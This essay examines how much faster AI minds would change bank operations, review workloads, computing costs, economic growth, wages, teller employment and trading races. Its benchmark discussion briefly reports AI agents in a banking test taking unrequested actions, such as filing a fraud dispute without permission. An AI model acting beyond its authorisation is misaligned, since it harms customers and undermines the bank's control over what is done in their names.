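How much human involvement banks need depends on how often agents get things right. One public test of this is τ³-Banking, from the customer-service AI company Sierra. An agent plays a bank's support representative and chats with a simulated customer. It must find the right procedures in 698 documents on topics such as card replacement, disputed payments and identity checks, then carry them out with software tools, some of which it can discover only by reading the documents.

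At 240 words per minute, a person would need about ten hours to read the whole collection. A typical task draws on about 19 of the documents and takes nine or ten tool calls. In an example from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a customer disputes a transaction and asks for a higher credit limit. The agent has to notice that the policies for these two requests affect each other, handle the requests in the right order and refuse a later claim that contradicts the rules. The test checks the bank's simulated database at the end, so an agent that skips a step fails even if it is polite and helpful.

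The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on its first try in March 2026, and a later one reached 37.4%. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best score at launch was only about 40% even when the researchers gave the models the relevant ones. Some agents did everything the customer asked and then failed by doing something extra, such as filing a fraud dispute without permission.

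By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. The best score has roughly doubled in nine months, though differences in the test set-up may explain some of the rise.

Sierra also measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task in all four attempts. The model that scored 37.4% on the first try did so on 20.6% of tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent 37.4% chance of success, the figure would be only 0.374⁴, or about 2%. So the model succeeds reliably on some kinds of request and rarely on others. A bank that knows which is which can give it only the kinds it handles reliably.

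In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced τ³-Banking in its overall index of model intelligence with AutomationBench-AA, a broader test of office work. Its 657 tasks include finance, sales and customer support. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at the time, scored 68.5% when partly finished tasks counted, but it fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks without breaking a rule. The second figure matters more for a bank, since somebody has to find and finish the incomplete cases.

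These tests are deliberately hard, so a bank's average case would probably go better. Faster hardware alone wouldn't raise the scores, though.

### Reviewing 200,000 files

In the invented example, one fast worker processes 200,000 loan files a year. Suppose people review some of these files, spending 30 minutes on each, and each reviewer works 2,000 hours a year. Suppose also that 1% of the files contain a serious error, the bank picks files for review at random, and reviewers catch every error in the files they review.

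| Share of files reviewed | Reviewers needed | Files per reviewer | Gain over one person processing 200 files | Bad files nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 200,000 | 1,000 times | 1,960 |
| 10% | 5 | 40,000 | 200 times | 1,800 |
| All | 50 | 4,000 | 20 times | 0 |

Reviewing every file reduces a thousandfold gain to a twentyfold one. The fast mind's speed has almost no effect on this figure. If it ran at only 100 times human speed, the bank would need ten minds instead of one, but still 50 reviewers.

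A person who processes 200 files a year and gets 1% of them wrong produces 2 bad files. A worker a thousand times as fast, with the same error rate, would get 2,000 wrong out of 200,000, though 1,000 people processing those files at normal speed would together make as many errors. To keep the total at 2, the fast worker would need an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

The bank would have trouble even confirming a rate that low. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen files and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need to check 300 files without finding an error to show that the rate is below 1%, which would take 150 hours. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need to check 300,000 error-free files. That is more than the fast worker produces in a year, and checking them would take one reviewer 75 years.

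Correcting the errors takes time too. If staff have to redo each of the 2,000 bad files from scratch at 10 hours each, that is 20,000 hours, or ten more people on top of the 50 reviewers. If the agent's error rate were as high as in the τ³-Banking test, it would get 51.3% of the files right and leave 97,400 to redo, enough work for 487 people. With the reviewers, the bank would need 537 people for 200,000 files, or about 372 files each. A mind a thousand times as fast would then not even double the number of files per person.

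If the AI system rates its confidence in each file, reviewers can start with the lowest-rated files instead of picking at random. Suppose 80% of the errors are in the 10% of files with the lowest ratings. Five reviewers would then catch 1,600 of the 2,000 errors instead of 200. This works only if the system gives low ratings to the files it is likely to get wrong, and the worst errors are often in files it rates with high confidence. Reviewers can also miss errors, since someone who has just read 99 correct files may not read the hundredth very carefully.

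The software's errors are also less varied than those of a thousand employees, who misread different things and may notice one another's mistakes. A single model that misreads one kind of payslip does so in every file that contains one. At 100 files an hour, a fault that affects every file spoils 800 in an eight-hour day, while a human worker with the same misunderstanding would still be on the first.

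### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Such a fault grew quickly at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, in 2012, according to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight used a program to split customers' large orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician forgot the eighth, and nobody checked.

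The forgotten server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on, so when the market opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the eighth server. A change in 2005 had disconnected the function from the part of the program that counted the shares already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders.

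In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 per second. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Staff had a chance to stop it before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The old function then started running on those too, and the losses grew faster.

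Knight's program was far simpler than a digital mind, and a mind that understood its task might have noticed that it had bought the same shares thousands of times. But a digital mind can also misunderstand an instruction, and the engineers would have had the same 45 minutes to find the problem. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate automatic controls against such orders, and fined it $12 million. A limit on the total value of unexplained positions, which a computer can check in less than a millisecond, would have prevented most of the loss.

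Mistakes in loans are easier to correct than mistakes in trades because loans spend so long waiting. If reviewers find a fault in the invented bank's income checks within a few days, most of the affected files are still among the 5,500 open ones, and the bank can correct them before it pays anyone. Payments leave much less time, since a Fedwire transfer is final as soon as it goes through and the sender can only ask for the money back. At the average size of $5.4 million, 86 mistaken transfers would total more than Knight lost.

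## What a thousandfold gain would do to output, jobs and wages

Speed alone doesn't make work cheaper. A mind that runs a thousand times faster needs at least a thousand times as much computing power, so the same amount of thinking costs at least as much as before. With today's language models, it costs more. OpenAI charges six times as much per token for its fastest service as for its standard one. A bank that switched to faster minds would finish the thinking on its loan files in seconds, but its computing bill would not fall.

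A "thousandfold gain" can mean faster minds, more minds or cheaper computing. The table compares the three for a 2,000-hour job in which every step depends on the one before, assuming an hour of thinking at human speed costs $1.

| Change | Time to finish the job | Cost of the job | Thinking that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 hours | $2,000 | 1 million hours |
| Minds run 1,000 times faster | 2 hours | At least $2,000 | At most 1 million hours |
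| 1,000 times as many minds | 2,000 hours | $2,000 | 1 million hours |
| Computing costs a thousandth as much | 2,000 hours | $2 | 1 billion hours |

Only cheaper computing lets an economy do more thinking for the same money. Faster minds and extra copies both need more chips and electricity, and they compete for the same supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could together write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model, depending on how much text each request contains. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

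That capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, and at that rate it would be a thousand times larger in under six years. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, although the evidence is patchy. If demand keeps growing that fast, customers will have to outbid each other for the best models, and running some minds much faster will mean running fewer minds overall.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

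Some forecasts multiply speed by headcount to predict how fast technology will advance. Hanson examines one such calculation in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, an Overcoming Bias post defending his view of how long the em era would last. In this scenario, a million ems, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and a million times as fast, replace a field of a thousand people. Progress would be 100 billion times as fast, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

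Apart from the enormous cost of such a team, Hanson objects that research has diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers probably doubles the number of papers, but not the amount of useful progress. Where economists have measured the relationship, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers. A thousand times the research effort would then yield about 32 times the progress. Hanson adds that most innovation happens outside formal research, and that countries that spend more on research don't clearly grow faster.

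The square root alone doesn't rule out the forecast, because the square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, which would still shrink three centuries to about eight hours. Hanson's case therefore depends much more on what the team would cost and on how much innovation happens outside research. The measurements also come from adding people, who often duplicate each other's work. One fast researcher can build each result on the last, so speed may bring better returns than headcount, at least where researchers don't have to wait for experiments.

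### How far fast thinking can replace everything else

How much a thousandfold increase in thinking would add to output depends on how easily the economy can use thinking in place of other inputs, such as materials, machines, physical labour and human decisions. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, and firms respond by using 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 2.

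Let *F* be the amount of fast work, *E* the amount of everything else, *a* the weight of fast work in production and *σ* the elasticity. Then:

output = (*a* × *F*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *E*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

The formula raises each input to a power, takes a weighted average of the results, and then undoes the power. When the elasticity is below 1, the power is negative, so a very large input becomes a number close to zero and the scarcer input determines the result. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *F*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*).

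The table gives fast work a weight of one half and keeps everything else fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the fast work | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with *a* in place of the share of time spent thinking. The same thousandfold increase doubles output at that elasticity and multiplies it by 266 at an elasticity of 2, so the gain in output depends far more on the elasticity than on the exact speed.

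Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between fast digital thinking and everything else. The nearest evidence concerns capital and labour. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. With the same weights, a thousandfold increase in digital thinking would multiply output by between 1.8 and about 13.

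The elasticity also determines who earns the extra income. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the thousandfold case works out as follows.

| Elasticity | Share of income going to fast work (50% before) | Pay for an hour of other work | Pay for an hour of fast work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 4 times as high | 1/250,000 of its old level |
| 1 | 50% | 32 times as high | 1/32 of its old level |
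| 2 | 97% | 16 times as high | About half its old level |

People paid for work that fast minds also do would lose in every row of the table, while people who do other work would gain. An accountant, for example, might have to become an electrician to benefit.

The pay figures also show why firms wouldn't run a thousand times as much thinking even if they could. If the elasticity is 0.5 and thinking becomes a thousand times cheaper, firms would buy about 62 times as much of it, because beyond that point another hour would cost more than the output it added. Output would still be 1.97 times its old level, almost as high as with the full thousandfold increase.

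### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is the best-known advocate of low elasticities. He describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits the total, as a failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he points out that a person at an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive. That increase is 100,000 times as large as a thousandfold gain, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over the same half-century.

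Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously, but its price fell even faster. The formula predicts this when the elasticity is below 1, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the supply of everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share *s* of the economy's costs:

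output gain = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 1% at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that output would rise by 18% if half of all paid labour, or about a third of the economy, became infinitely productive, although their formula gives 19%. Making that third ten times as productive would give nearly the whole 19%, and a further hundredfold increase would add about 0.1%.

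This calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated work produce nothing new. Erdil and Besiroglu instead start from an economy that can move its resources to whichever tasks need them. If all the freed people and machines moved to the remaining work and were just as useful there, the gain would be larger by a further factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of the economy automated | Elasticity | Output if freed resources stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining work |
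|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The last column is too optimistic for any short period, since a loan officer can't retrain as a nurse in a week and a computer server can't lay bricks. Over decades, it is probably closer to the truth than the column before it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that even partial automation could raise output a great deal despite bottlenecks, but they distinguish this one-time rise from permanently faster growth.

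Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks in their main model, which simulates growth over many decades. In one scenario, machines keep improving relative to people by about 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business as a whole since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, income in this model becomes infinite before 2060, so the model stops making sense before then and something it leaves out would set the limit.

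These results depend on how many tasks firms automated in each period, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound for the business-wide figure drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. They also warn that the paper is preliminary and its numbers may change.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies about growth to weak links. Some of the disagreement is also about when automation will come. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation sooner, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario discussed there.

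Other economists expect AI to add little to growth. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7 points. At the higher rate, the economy would be about 7% larger after ten years than it would be without AI.

### Robots and wages

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link: computers can do calculations at enormous speed, but people must still decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test. A capable digital mind could make those decisions too. The remaining scarce inputs would then be mostly physical, and proponents of explosive growth argue that robots would supply them.

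Today an economy can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people. If robots run by digital minds could do every task, including building more robots, factories could produce labour. More robots would produce more output, part of which would go into building still more robots. Tasks that only people can do would no longer hold growth back, though land, ores and energy still might.

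Economic models differ in how they treat these remaining limits. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, includes inputs that can't be expanded, and the tasks people still do can limit the gains from automating others. But it represents the relationship between human and AI labour with a single fixed number, and it leaves out laws that might reserve some jobs, such as a judge's, for people.

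Hanson uses similar reasoning to forecast an economy that doubles every month or so. He relies on the time factories need to reproduce themselves and on the trend in growth rates from foraging to farming to industry. He attributes the acceleration mainly to factories that can make workers as quickly as any other equipment, not to faster thinking. He also credits stronger competition and the larger role of computers.

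Hanson expects wages to fall close to the cost of hardware. Whenever an em (an emulated human brain) earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy, and the extra copies push wages down. He thinks nearly all wages would end up within about a factor of four of the cost of renting, powering and cooling the hardware. If running an em cost $2 per hour of thinking, it would earn at most about $8, and a human could charge no more than that for the same desk work.

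This forecast assumes competitive markets, light regulation, cheap copying and enough competition between ems. Hanson puts "enough" at about 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. A worldwide agreement to limit copying could keep wages higher, though he thinks enforcing it would require heavy surveillance. He expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of this economy, presumably on income from property, so anyone who owned nothing would be in serious trouble.

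Jones's argument about weak links implies that human wages will rise, while Hanson's argument about copies implies that they will fall. As long as production needs something that only people can do, cheaper thinking makes that work more valuable. Once digital minds and robots can do everything production needs, people have to compete with copies on price.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Banking's past large speed-ups show how employment can respond. Cash machines took over tellers' most common tasks, and American banks installed them much faster from the mid-1990s. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more to win customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. By themselves, these two changes would have cut urban teller jobs by about 7%, but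 the total number of tellers nationwide did not fall. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more advising customers and selling them services.

Bessen compares this with weaving. In the 19th century, power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98%, so each hour of work produced 50 times as much. Factory weaving jobs still increased, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. But factory wages stagnated for decades before they rose, since workers needed skills that few places taught at first.

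Teller employment has since fallen. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 teller jobs in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. By 2025 there were 339,200, according to *Tellers*, a page from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects another 13% to disappear by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30%, which implies a starting figure closer to 490,000. The Ford School and Burning Glass evidently count tellers differently, but the decline is large on either count.

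The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in teller jobs mainly to online banking. Customers who can deposit a cheque with their phone don't need to visit a branch, whereas cash machines only made visits quicker. Lower branch costs once protected tellers' jobs, but they no longer do now that banks are closing branches.

When output per worker rises 50-fold, as it did in weaving, employment holds up only if customers want 50 times as much. If fast digital minds raised output per worker a thousandfold, customers would have to want a thousand times as much. They might well want that much more software or medical advice if it were nearly free, but a bank is unlikely to find a thousand times as many people who want a mortgage and can repay it.

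### The race to trade first

Stock-trading firms paid for a roughly thousandfold speed-up, and society gained little from it. Traders usually measured their races in milliseconds around 2011, and in microseconds, sometimes nanoseconds, by 2021.

The races happen because prices on an exchange can be briefly out of date. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares at £10.00, and a price change on another exchange shows that they are now worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy the shares first. They may all see the price change at the same moment, but the exchange handles messages one at a time, so one has to come first. Firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to the exchange's computers to gain a few microseconds.

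Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much these races cost. Ordinary market data record only successful messages, so researchers couldn't see who had lost. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message about shares in 350 large companies sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or cancel.

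The study found 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the shares of the average company among the 100 largest. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and in about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived after the loser's. Races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

A typical race was worth only about £2, but races across the world's stock markets were worth around $5 billion a year in total. Other investors pay for this, because firms that offer to trade have to charge more to cover their losses to faster rivals. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.005% of the money traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Without the races, the cost of trading immediately would be 17% lower.

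In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for speed on the exchanges' rules rather than on the traders. They propose collecting orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, then matching them all at a single price. Arriving a microsecond earlier would then almost never matter, and firms would have to compete on price. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would have 100 subjective seconds to consider each order, but it would have no reason to pay for a faster cable.

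Computerised trading helped investors at first. Studies that Aquilina and colleagues cite found that trading became much cheaper after computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Later, firms raced to be faster than their rivals. When every firm speeds up equally, each pays for equipment that gives it no advantage over the others.

Much business activity mixes the two kinds of gain. If a bank approves a good loan a day sooner, the borrower benefits from having the money a day sooner. The bank may also take the customer from a slower rival, which is worth just as much to the bank but adds nothing to the economy. The gains from fast minds in sales, litigation or negotiation could easily be of this second kind, with each side buying more speed because the other has.

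### Employment since ChatGPT

Evidence of AI's effect on jobs so far comes mainly from comparing occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

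They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and base pay hardly reacted.

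The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, which would explain why beginners suffer first.

They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

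According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025, by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues, that found no widespread fall in employment across exposed occupations as a whole. Both findings can be true because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce, so a drop in their hiring barely changes total employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this research as still in its "first inning".

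Most of the gap for young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more. Reduced hiring can shrink an occupation quickly. BLS expects about 26,800 openings for bank tellers each year, all to replace people who leave. If banks left these openings unfilled, they would lose about 8% of their tellers in the first year without dismissing anyone, and at that rate about half in eight or nine years.

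We can learn little from these studies about the effect of speed, because the default speed of the best models barely changed between early 2024 and 2026, while their abilities improved enormously. If AI did cause the gap, employers were probably responding to what the models could do and what they cost. People also still supervised most of the work during the period studied, so the small overall effects don't rule out much larger ones if digital minds could run whole operations on their own.
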